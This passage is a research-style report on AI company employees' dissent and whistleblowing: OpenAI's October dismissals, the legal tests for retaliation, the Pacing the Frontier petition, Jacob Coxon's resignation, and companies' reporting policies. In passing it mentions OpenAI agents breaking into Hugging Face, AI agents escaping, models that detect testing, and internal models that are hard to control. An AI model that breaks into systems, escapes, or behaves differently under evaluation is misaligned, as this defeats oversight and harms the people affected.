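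An employer's explanations matter too, especially if they change. Under *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), a discrimination case, jurors who find an employer's stated reason false may infer that the employer is hiding an unlawful one. If Calder first says that it cut the tester's job to save money and later says that she leaked a document, at least one statement is misleading. But an explanation can become more detailed without changing, as it would if Calder first said that she leaked something and later said what it was.

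Employers often have both a legitimate reason and a retaliatory one for disciplining an employee. Several American whistleblower laws handle this with the contributing-factor test, which the Supreme Court clarified in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS, and securities rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant them. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards, in February 2012, and said it was cutting jobs because of financial difficulties. A jury sided with Murray, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial court hadn't required him to prove that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent".

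The Supreme Court unanimously held that employees suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report certain kinds of fraud, don't have to prove that their employer bore them ill will. They have to show only that the report played some part in the employer's decision. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the report. California's general whistleblower law has the same two steps.

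Shifting the burden of proof can decide a case. Suppose Calder's tester reports the three runs, and Calder later catches her sending colleagues' personal data to her home email. She proves that managers took her report into account when they dismissed her, but it's unclear whether they would have dismissed her for the data alone. Courts don't give "clear and convincing" a fixed percentage, but suppose it means 75%.

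| Chance that Calder would have dismissed her anyway | If she must prove that her report made the difference | Under the contributing-factor test |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | She wins | She wins |
| 60% | Calder wins | She wins |
| 90% | Calder wins | Calder wins |

Calder loses under the contributing-factor test even if there is a 60% chance that it would have dismissed her anyway. A good argument for this result is that Calder holds most of the records and could have kept better ones. But a verdict against a company then doesn't prove that the company set out to silence someone, and a company that wins under the stricter rule may still have let the report influence its decision.

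Courts are also slow. In February 2025, 13 years after UBS dismissed Murray, the appeals court set aside his verdict for a second time and ordered a new trial because of how the trial judge had explained the word "contributing" to the jury.

### Applying the tests to OpenAI

In the October case, the timing fits both sides' accounts. METR's report and The Information's article appeared within days of each other, about a month before the dismissals. Dismissals at that point could have been punishment for Korbak's dealings with METR, or the result of a search for leakers that the article prompted and that lasted through September. Knowing when OpenAI opened its investigation and what prompted it would be much more useful.

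OpenAI can point out that it did not dismiss all of the hundreds of employees who signed the petition, and that its statement praised the three researchers' "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". This is good evidence that it had no policy of dismissing all critics, but weaker evidence that it did not retaliate against these three, who may have been more influential than most signatories or more closely involved with outsiders.

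A closer comparison would be with employees who did similar things for reasons unrelated to safety. Some may have used disappearing messages to chat with friends at rival companies, opened the wrong email, or shown an edited document to an outside expert. If OpenAI only warned those people, its case would look much weaker, but if it dismissed them too, the October dismissals would look like ordinary, if strict, discipline. The House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The answer could reveal a pattern, but it would leave out employees who did similar things for other reasons, who are the most useful for comparison.

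From 1 to 9 October, OpenAI's public explanation always concerned sensitive information, although the company later described the problem as more extensive. But it may have told Korbak something different. He says it gave his communication with METR as the reason, whereas Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face breach. If a record of his meeting confirms his account, OpenAI left a very important fact out of its public explanation. If OpenAI gave its reasons only orally and nobody took notes, a court would have to choose between two recollections.

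The contributing-factor test would be especially awkward to apply to Korbak, because his alleged misconduct and his safety work overlap. A court could separate them by asking whether OpenAI would have dismissed an engineer who communicated in the same way with a contractor about data-centre cooling. If so, Korbak was probably dismissed for how he communicated. If not, the subject probably mattered, which would count against OpenAI if the law protected his communication at all.

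Wang's case depends more on whether the punishment was proportionate. If she opened one email by accident and immediately reported it, dismissal seems harsh, and courts sometimes treat an unusually harsh penalty as a sign of another motive. But OpenAI may have found something she has not described. Balesni's account should be the easiest to check, since the board members and executives he says he worked with could say whether they knew what he was doing.

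Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports the researchers' shared view that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken. The company also gave one explanation for all three dismissals. Outsiders don't have to accept either explanation for all three, since OpenAI could have had good grounds to dismiss one researcher but not another.

### Why a justified dismissal can still chill speech

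A chilling effect occurs when people who have not been punished stay silent because they fear they would be if they spoke up. It depends on what colleagues believe, and colleagues who haven't seen the evidence against the three researchers are in much the same position as if no evidence existed. OpenAI's assurance that it never dismisses people for raising concerns can't help them much, since a company that did dismiss people for that would probably say the same.

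Suppose a researcher who remains at OpenAI deals with METR in ten ways, including calls, shared documents, informal lunches and Signal messages, and only one of them breaks the company's rules. If OpenAI says which one, she can stop it and continue with the other nine. If it doesn't, she may stop all ten, or ask a manager's permission each time. METR then learns less, and later, although nobody has told her to withhold anything. The most cautious employees will probably stop first, and they may be the least likely to leak a secret.

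Companies have a reason to keep their rules vague, since a very precise rule can show a would-be leaker how to stay just within it. But this is a better argument for keeping detection methods secret than for leaving employees unsure whether they may have lunch with an evaluator.

Evidence of a chilling effect at OpenAI comes mainly from Korbak and his colleagues, who have an interest in the claim and no longer work there. Their publicity may have contributed to the effect. Wang warned the remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. She may be right, but an employee who had never worried about METR could reasonably start worrying after reading that. A survey of OpenAI's staff by someone they trusted would be better evidence, especially if the same questions had been asked before October.

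### What a company could disclose

A company could do much to reduce this fear without publishing anyone's personnel file. The simplest step is to give dismissed employees written reasons and let them publish the document with secrets removed. Much of the privacy at stake is theirs to give up. Korbak, Wang and Balesni have already discussed their dismissals publicly, so protecting their privacy is a weak reason for OpenAI to withhold the explanation from them, although it would still have to protect colleagues and witnesses.

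OpenAI could also publish the rule it believes the researchers broke, with the date it took effect. Korbak says the policies were still changing during the investigation, and a dated text would show whether he is right. The company could state the type of breach it alleges without revealing the contents, for instance whether someone disclosed a model's design or used an unapproved messaging app. In their letter, the researchers similarly urged OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

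Comparing dismissal rates could show whether a company treats critics more harshly. Suppose that over three years Calder finds 60 employees who mishandled information, 20 of whom had recently raised a safety concern. If Calder dismissed eight of those 20 and four of the other 40, the rates would be 40% and 10%, and Calder would need to explain the difference. If it dismissed two of the 20 and four of the 40, both rates would be 10%, which would be much more reassuring.

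These rates could still mislead if the critics' breaches were more serious, or if Calder searched for breaches mainly among its critics. For example, if it checked only critics' phones for disappearing messages, it would miss any on other employees' phones. Calder should also report how many investigations it opened into each group. To avoid identifying anyone, it could combine several years of figures, or let an outside lawyer read the files and publish only a conclusion about whether critics were treated differently.

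Companies can disclose less in some cases. In the "adult mode" dispute, for example, a detailed account of the discrimination complaint could identify the male employee. But OpenAI could probably say whether it received the complaint before or after the executive objected to the launch.

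## What has public dissent by AI employees changed?

Employees of AI companies have at least twice got most of what they publicly demanded. In 2018 Google gave up a military contract after thousands of its staff objected, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff won the return of the chief executive the board had dismissed. The warnings of 2026 reached far more people, but their effect is harder to judge. They came during a run of security breaches that had already alarmed politicians and the companies' own leaders, so much of what followed might have happened anyway.

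A decision is more likely to have resulted from employees' speech if nobody was already planning it, or if the people who made it cited the speech as a reason. Speech may influence a decision without holding anyone to account, because accountability requires information, an answer from those responsible and the possibility of consequences.

### Google staff and Project Maven

In March 2018, Gizmodo revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Within weeks, more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". About 4,000 eventually signed, nearly 5% of the staff of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and about a dozen people resigned.

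Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff on 1 June that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. She reportedly said that the backlash had been terrible for the company, which is good evidence that the protest caused the decision. A week later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

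All three steps followed here. The public learned of a contract it hadn't known about, managers had to defend it to their staff, and Google gave up the work. But the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and the ban on weapons was only a company policy. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that Google reversed it in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it. When Google staff organised again in February 2026, in support of Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, just over 160 of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees had signed by the evening of the 26th. That was an early count, and some signers withheld their names.

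### The letter that brought Sam Altman back

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later, most of the staff signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman. Altman returned within days, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

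The employees' threat to leave was probably decisive, although Microsoft and other investors were also pressing for Altman's return. The employees also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion and might have withdrawn if he had stayed away. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that people at the company were afraid to oppose Altman. If she is right, some of the 700 employees who signed did so because they were afraid to refuse.

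This was the most effective protest by AI employees so far, and it weakened a check on management. The directors were the only people inside OpenAI who could overrule the chief executive, and they lost their jobs for doing so. The staff acted before they knew the board's reasons. A law firm investigated afterwards, and in March 2024, four months after the protest, OpenAI published a summary of its findings. The summary gave the public a partial explanation, blaming a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety.

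### The Pacing the Frontier petition

AI employees published their largest joint statement on safety on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and soon passed 1,200. Korbak and colleagues count 394 signatories from OpenAI. They credit their co-author Jasmine Wang with coining "pacing" in this sense.

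*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting systems could improve faster than people can understand or control them. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing this work. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it asks nothing of the signatories' employers. Some signatories went further in personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

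Signing the petition was hardly dissent for most signatories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff at Meta were in a different position because Mark Zuckerberg argued the same day that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was itself more dangerous, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), a Chinese account of the launch. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the petition.

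The petition is also unlikely to have caused what the companies did next, because several had already taken its side. Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause on 4 June, and the head of Google DeepMind had proposed an American-led international body two weeks before the launch. In September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI began a narrower version of that access in November. The petition may have contributed to these steps, but none of them is the international effort that the signatories requested. Altman said he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, which falls short of a government programme.

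Outsiders learned from the petition that concern about speed was common among senior people at rival companies. The employers agreed, which required little of them because the request was addressed to someone else.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text. On the evening of 8 September 2026, he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. The Next Web reports that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that he had spent three years researching pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, but he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for only four months.

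He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". He complained that their safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He argued that people at Anthropic understand the danger but feel they must get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He thought that private companies should not make this decision alone, and that the remedy might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

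His posts and his interview with Mills mixed claims of very different kinds:

| Coxon's claim | Kind of claim | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Fact about beliefs, already partly public | A survey of staff |
| Executives express fear privately and choose milder words for the press | New factual claim, without names or examples | Messages, or accounts from people who were present |
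| Models know when someone is testing them | Fact that researchers had already published | Test records |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgement | Agreement on what responsible conduct requires |
| Pressure to race will make companies cut corners | Prediction | Their later conduct |
| Private companies should not decide alone | Political judgement | No test would settle it |

The claim about executives could have embarrassed the companies most, but he gave outsiders no way to check it. He told Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. That is useful testimony about the mood at work, but it includes no example of a decision that the mood distorted.

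A colleague, Evan Hubinger, gave more specific information. He leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally saw a greater than 10% risk of human extinction from AI within ten years. Coxon's period was shorter, with only a few years left. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was "not clearly on track to". Few people are better placed to know whether such a plan exists, and an outsider could test his statement by asking Anthropic to produce one.

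### Whether Coxon was a whistleblower

Mills's headline calls Coxon a whistleblower, but Coxon gave a general warning and did not allege wrongdoing at Anthropic. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He just about qualifies as a whistleblower because the term can include people who disclose a danger, but not in the narrower sense of someone who exposes a hidden wrong.

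The label matters because the two kinds of speech put different demands on a company. If the tester at the imaginary company Calder says publicly that managers dropped the hardest questions, Calder has to admit it, deny it or refuse to answer. If she says only that Calder is racing towards disaster, its chief executive can agree with her and carry on as before. Her legal protection may also depend on what she reported. And if people expect every "whistleblower" to bring evidence of misconduct, they may dismiss a sincere warning about the future because it offers no such evidence.

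### Why so many people saw it

The first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, a technology blogger's account of the affair (paddo, 2026). When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", his post got 6 million views. Mrinank Sharma's got about 1 million when he left Anthropic in February 2026. One person can account for several views.

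In paddo's opinion, the replies made the difference. People inside the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations, but this time Hubinger agreed with Coxon, and two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate". This is plausible, since Hubinger replied within hours. But the Wall Street Journal had also published an exclusive interview 18 minutes before the posts appeared, and the escapes of AI agents over the summer had prepared the audience. Insiders' fears were also already public, since more than a thousand insiders had signed a petition in July.

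### How Anthropic answered

In an official statement to CBS, Anthropic described its safeguards as among the strongest in the industry. Amodei was much less defensive, telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying, "We need to slow down."

Amodei and Coxon agreed about the danger far more than about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Under his proposal, Anthropic would set its own pace and invite evaluators to watch. Employees who hear their chief executive endorse a critic have some reason to think that they can criticise the company too, so paddo goes too far in concluding that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". But his agreement left Anthropic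 in charge of the decision that Coxon wanted to take away from the company.

It is also uncertain how much of this was a response to Coxon. The essay appeared four days after his posts, but paddo describes a coordinated launch involving four chief executives. That is a short time to arrange such a launch, so some of the preparation may have happened before he posted.

### Congress and the New York City Council

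Lawmakers reacted more widely than they had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for action. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) lists their proposals, which ranged from a special session to a mandatory "kill switch" in AI systems.

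Many of these ideas were older than the resignation. Senator Ted Cruz pointed to a bill on catastrophic risks that he was preparing with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, and paddo says Sanders is already drafting it. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, an idea that a House Democrat had also pitched privately to his party's leaders. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a safety bill the following week. Coxon may have sped some of this up, and he certainly gave politicians an occasion to talk about it.

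The people who controlled the timetable showed less interest. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess, and its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. Many Democrats talked about acting in 2027 if they won a majority. Later in the autumn President Trump announced that the industry would police itself, nearly the opposite of what Coxon wanted.

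The link between Coxon's speech and an official response is clearer in New York City, where City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked him to testify on 5 October and he agreed. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) names Daniel Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, as the other expected critics. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to send representatives, three of them only after Menin's office warned that they could face a subpoena. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not responded.

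The council could therefore make companies turn up to answer questions, which 169 million views could not do. The answers would depend partly on whom the companies sent. Anthropic chose the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, while the other three chose policy staff, who might know little about a particular test. Coxon could explain in his testimony why he was worried, but a councillor who wanted to question Anthropic about a specific failure would have needed another source. The council was also considering bills to require outside validation of some AI systems and to reward whistleblowers. However, it has authority only within the city, and Coxon's warning was about a global race.

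### Doubts about unreleased models

In November, employees who had stayed in their jobs gave a more specific warning. Mills reported for Axios on the 24th that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Unlike most of what Coxon wrote, this concerns systems that already exist. An evaluator with access could check it by testing how well the companies control them. But the report gives outsiders no test result or incident to examine, and they can't tell what share of the workforce "many" represents.

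In response, OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Its point about internal models is a good one, since a model that its own developers struggle to control can do damage even if it is never released. But "could" and "might" are weak commitments. If either company later delays a model, it will be hard to tell whether the employees' doubts, a failed test or a commercial problem caused the delay.

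### The charge of alarmism

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October to complain about his "alarmist approach". *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno cited Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Anthropic was about to list its shares, and Moreno said he could not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning them that the product might lead to their extinction. He also objected that such warnings do not tell people how AI can defend them against the same threats.

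The point about investors is straightforward to answer. If Anthropic's leaders believe their product could be catastrophic, the people buying its shares ought to know, and The Straits Times reports that the company's listing documents do warn of "existential risks to humanity". Moreno's question is harder to answer because it is about conduct. He asked why anyone who believed this would go on building the product. Coxon, who resigned, had asked much the same question.

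Other sceptics suspect that the warnings are good for business. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes their view that talk of catastrophe makes AI products seem all-powerful. Moreno mentioned that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion for Anthropic, about 42 times its revenue. The warnings had evidently not deterred them, but this doesn't show that the warnings attracted them. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, which was also preparing to list. He might profit from general excitement about AI, although the temporary ban he suggested would probably reduce the value of those shares.

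Critics also noticed how well organised Coxon's resignation was. He gave a newspaper interview, and three accounts that specialise in AI policy shared his posts within 15 minutes. paddo interprets this as an ordinary press embargo, which anyone leaving with a message might arrange. Such planning doesn't affect whether Coxon was right, but it is a reason not to treat the size of his audience as a measure of spontaneous public opinion.

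The criticism that these employees are unrepresentative is partly fair. Axios put OpenAI's workforce at fewer than 10,000 in February, so the 394 signatories may have been as little as 4% of it. The Anthropic staff who publicly backed Coxon included the head of alignment research, whose job already involves these concerns. Coxon is a partial exception, because he had spent his career making models more capable. But a minority can be right, and no poll has measured what OpenAI's other employees think.

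Exaggeration would make it harder for the next employee who speaks out to be believed. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually damage their own credibility. A lawmaker who reacts that way may also ignore a colleague of Coxon's who comes with documents.

The most damaging criticism of Coxon's warning is that it lacks checkable evidence. He partly conceded this in his interview when he said he had seen no misconduct at Anthropic, where he had worked for four months. But he had spent most of his three years at OpenAI, and a council member or a journalist could still ask him what he saw there.

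## What happens to a concern raised inside an AI company?

When an employee reports a concern about her company through a formal channel, the company itself decides how to classify the concern, who will look into it and how much to tell her. OpenAI has published its main rules for handling such reports and Anthropic has published some of its own, but most other developers of advanced models have published very little.

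Suppose an engineer at OpenAI learns that her team launched a model without a biological-weapons test that the company's *Preparedness Framework* required. She asks about it in a meeting, gets no clear answer and decides to report it.

### Two routes through OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy of 12 January 2026 invites reports from employees, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company (OpenAI, 2026). Under the policy, contractors should go to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees. An employee can tell her manager, HR, the legal team or the Compliance team. She can also use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour channel for anonymous reports that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026).

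OpenAI's Compliance team runs its line for reporting concerns. The company promises that it cannot use technical data to identify someone who reports anonymously, and that Compliance can send that person questions without learning their name. But if someone reports a missing test that only five people knew about, the content of the report will narrow down who could have sent it.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct very differently from what it calls "AI Safety Concerns".

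| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI tries to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people made the decision with enough information |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| Acknowledgement | Within two business days, as an aim | No deadline |
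| Update | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | No deadline |
| Who else may hear of it | The board's Audit Committee | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Formal investigation | Yes, if the allegation is credible and specific enough | No |

If OpenAI treats the engineer's report as a misconduct complaint and she files it on Monday 2 March, she should get an acknowledgement by Wednesday and an update by 1 April. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to establish whether anyone broke a rule. The investigator then meets with "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases to ask about retaliation. Its examples of such cases are complaints about retaliation, discrimination, harassment and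 hostile workplaces, so it might not contact someone who reported a skipped test.

If OpenAI treats the report as a safety concern, Compliance checks whether "the right decision makers" made the decision with sufficient information. It may conclude that they did, or refer the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee. OpenAI says this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

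### Which route the skipped test would take

OpenAI's first example of a safety concern is noncompliance with the *Preparedness Framework*, but its examples of misconduct include "intentional violations" of its own AI safety policies, so the category depends on why the team skipped the test. The engineer has a safety concern if someone forgot the test, but a case of misconduct if a manager knew it was mandatory and launched anyway. A breach of the law counts as misconduct even if it was accidental, so the category could also depend on whether California law required OpenAI to run the test.

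The engineer probably doesn't know why nobody ran it. Interviews and documents could show why, but she gets those only if OpenAI opens an investigation, so her wording may matter a great deal. OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes that misconduct "may have occurred", so if she has seen a message suggesting that the manager knew, she can allege misconduct without being certain. OpenAI does not explain who chooses the category in an unclear case, or whether a review becomes an investigation if evidence of intent turns up.

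The same fact could lead to opposite conclusions in the two routes. Suppose Compliance discovers that the executive in charge knew about the missing test and approved the launch. This is reassuring in a safety review, because the right person made an informed decision, but in a misconduct case it is evidence of an intentional violation, unless the framework allowed the executive to waive the test.

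OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the lighter process. Many safety disputes are about judgement, such as whether a set of test questions is good enough, and interviewing witnesses is a poor way to settle them. People might also argue less freely if any objection could put a colleague under investigation. The argument is weaker when the concern is that nobody ran a required test.

OpenAI lists security breaches as misconduct without mentioning intent, and its examples include mishandling restricted data and using unauthorised communication channels. Read literally, the policy lets OpenAI investigate an employee who accidentally mishandles a file, but calls only for a review when an employee forgets a biological-weapons test. These examples may also be relevant to the October dismissals, given the reports about disappearing Signal messages, but OpenAI has not publicly identified the rule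 that the three researchers broke.

Since September 2026, OpenAI has had a separate process for misbehaviour by its models, described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The engineer could use it if the untested model later deceived someone, but it would probably not help her with the skipped test, which was a human failure.

### Going outside the company

Under OpenAI's policy, staff are "always free" to report a concern to an outside authority, and they don't have to tell the company first. The authorities include Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California attorney general, whose hotline the policy links to. This clearly answers the 2024 complaint that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require permission for such reports.

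OpenAI's policy counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", as misconduct. An appendix for the European Union acknowledges that the law there may protect public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example if earlier reports led to no appropriate action in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent. An engineer in Dublin who takes evidence to a newspaper might therefore have protection that the policy does not offer a colleague in San Francisco with the same evidence.

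The policy also doesn't protect an engineer who asks an independent expert at METR, without permission, whether the missing test matters, because METR is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency. Even a government institute that tests models might not qualify if it has no enforcement powers and no legal authority to receive reports. The three dismissed researchers say they got into trouble over working with outsiders, although OpenAI has repeatedly denied to Huo and others that it punished the researchers for doing so.

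OpenAI defends its limits by saying that raising a concern is different from revealing trade secrets, which it also considers important to US national security. That is a good reason to stop the engineer from sending METR the model's design, but a weaker reason to stop her from telling METR that nobody ran a test.

### The same report at Anthropic

Anthropic first published a reporting policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, so an engineer could report a skipped test that the framework required without first working out whether anyone had skipped it on purpose.

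AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes how Anthropic employees can report concerns anonymously through a platform supplied by NAVEX, an outside company. The platform gives them a password to log back in and answer questions, and they can use it from their own devices or after leaving the company. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern the officer's own behaviour.

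The officer knows the framework better than almost anyone, but he and the chief executive also decide whether to release a model. The engineer may not know whether he approved this launch, so she could send her complaint to the person responsible for it. If she knew he had approved it, her complaint would go to another executive, not to an independent director.

Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and told the Future of Life Institute that the new version adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. That could help an engineer who isn't sure what the framework requires. But the institute gave Anthropic no points for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, and none for deadlines to acknowledge a report or give feedback, so the engineer has no date by which she should expect a response. Anthropic has promised to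 update its board on reports every quarter, so directors should eventually hear about the skipped test.

Anthropic's published policy covers fewer kinds of violation than OpenAI's, because Anthropic deals with other violations of law and company rules in an unpublished internal policy. AIWI called the relationship between the policies "a bit confusing", and an engineer who thought the skipped test was also illegal might need to use both. The published policy may cover more people than OpenAI's, since it seems to include research partners and evaluation organisations. An outside tester who noticed the skipped test could therefore probably report it too.

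AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The praise is a little generous, because a California law requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal channel took effect two weeks later.

### What other companies have published

Google DeepMind has no published whistleblowing policy of its own. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google said its policy was public, but cited its general code of conduct and mentioned several internal policies that outsiders cannot read. In 2026, Google reported no changes.

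Meta does not publish its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy but summarises it in a public code of conduct. It told the institute that it was developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic risks. Reports would ultimately go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. If an employee reported a skipped test, the last two may have the expertise to understand the concern, but they may also have helped decide to skip the test.

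As of 3 June 2026, the institute had found no published policy at xAI, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Z.ai. Mistral says it has a formal policy, and xAI says its staff can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Alibaba's code of ethics prohibits retaliation and directs employees to take concerns to a compliance officer.

The institute also scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mainly from international standards for whistleblowing systems. The table shows the overall averages and the scores most relevant to the skipped test.

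| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can read | Full policy | Policy on breaches of the safety framework | Google's code of conduct | Code of conduct and harassment policy |
| Covers breaches of the safety framework | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Acknowledgement within seven days | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects reports to outside AI safety bodies | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
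| Protects going to the media as a last resort | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Right to appeal | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Measures how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

None of the other five companies averaged more than 1.0. Google's high score needs the most caution because it depends mainly on what the company told the institute about documents Google has not published. Outsiders therefore cannot check its score of 10 for protecting disclosure to the media. By contrast, AIWI's *AI Companies*, the open call for its publication campaign, cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three.

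Some of OpenAI's scores are also debatable. It got full marks for prompt acknowledgement, although its aim of responding within two days applies only to reports of misconduct. It got zero for anonymous two-way communication, even though its policy describes it. Differences of a few tenths between the top three companies therefore mean very little.

### What the companies reported about themselves

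OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also answered the institute's 2026 survey questions on whistleblowing, while Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped them. The institute did not audit the companies' answers.

All three claimed that the staff who handle reports can investigate senior managers on their own initiative and hire outside experts without approval. These powers would matter if an executive had ordered the team to skip the test. But under OpenAI's published policy, the investigator agrees on the outcome with a manager, and the policy does not explain what happens if the manager objects.

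The companies also had to choose which of five kinds of concern their policies explicitly cover. Anthropic and Meta chose all five. OpenAI left out the category covering misleading statements to outsiders about AI capabilities, or differences between what the company claims in public and what it does internally. If OpenAI had announced that the model in the invented case passed every required test, the engineer could report the missing test as a safety concern, but she would have to fit the false announcement into a more general category, such as a violation of law. This omission is probably the most important one for members of the public deciding whether to believe a company's safety claims.

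OpenAI overstated how well its policy protects outside disclosure. Asked about disclosure to regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups, it chose "Full – broadly protected", but added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies. The institute gave OpenAI half marks for media disclosure.

OpenAI was more candid about contracts. It acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could limit some public disclosures, though not reports made internally or to regulators. It said it now uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides promise not to criticise each other. A departing engineer who signed such an agreement could still report the skipped test to a regulator, but she might have to be careful about discussing it in public.

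Meta's answers show the limits of a survey. It reported that it protects former employees from retaliation, while its arbitration order against Sarah Wynn-Williams remained in force. The institute called Meta's policy scores "reasonable" but said the company's enforcement of the non-disparagement agreement undermined them.

### AIWI's assessment of OpenAI

OpenAI's policy has improved considerably. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) offered feedback only "on a case-by-case basis" to people who gave their names when reporting a concern, and asked employees not to investigate for themselves. Transformer criticised the earlier arrangement because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company in any resulting dispute.

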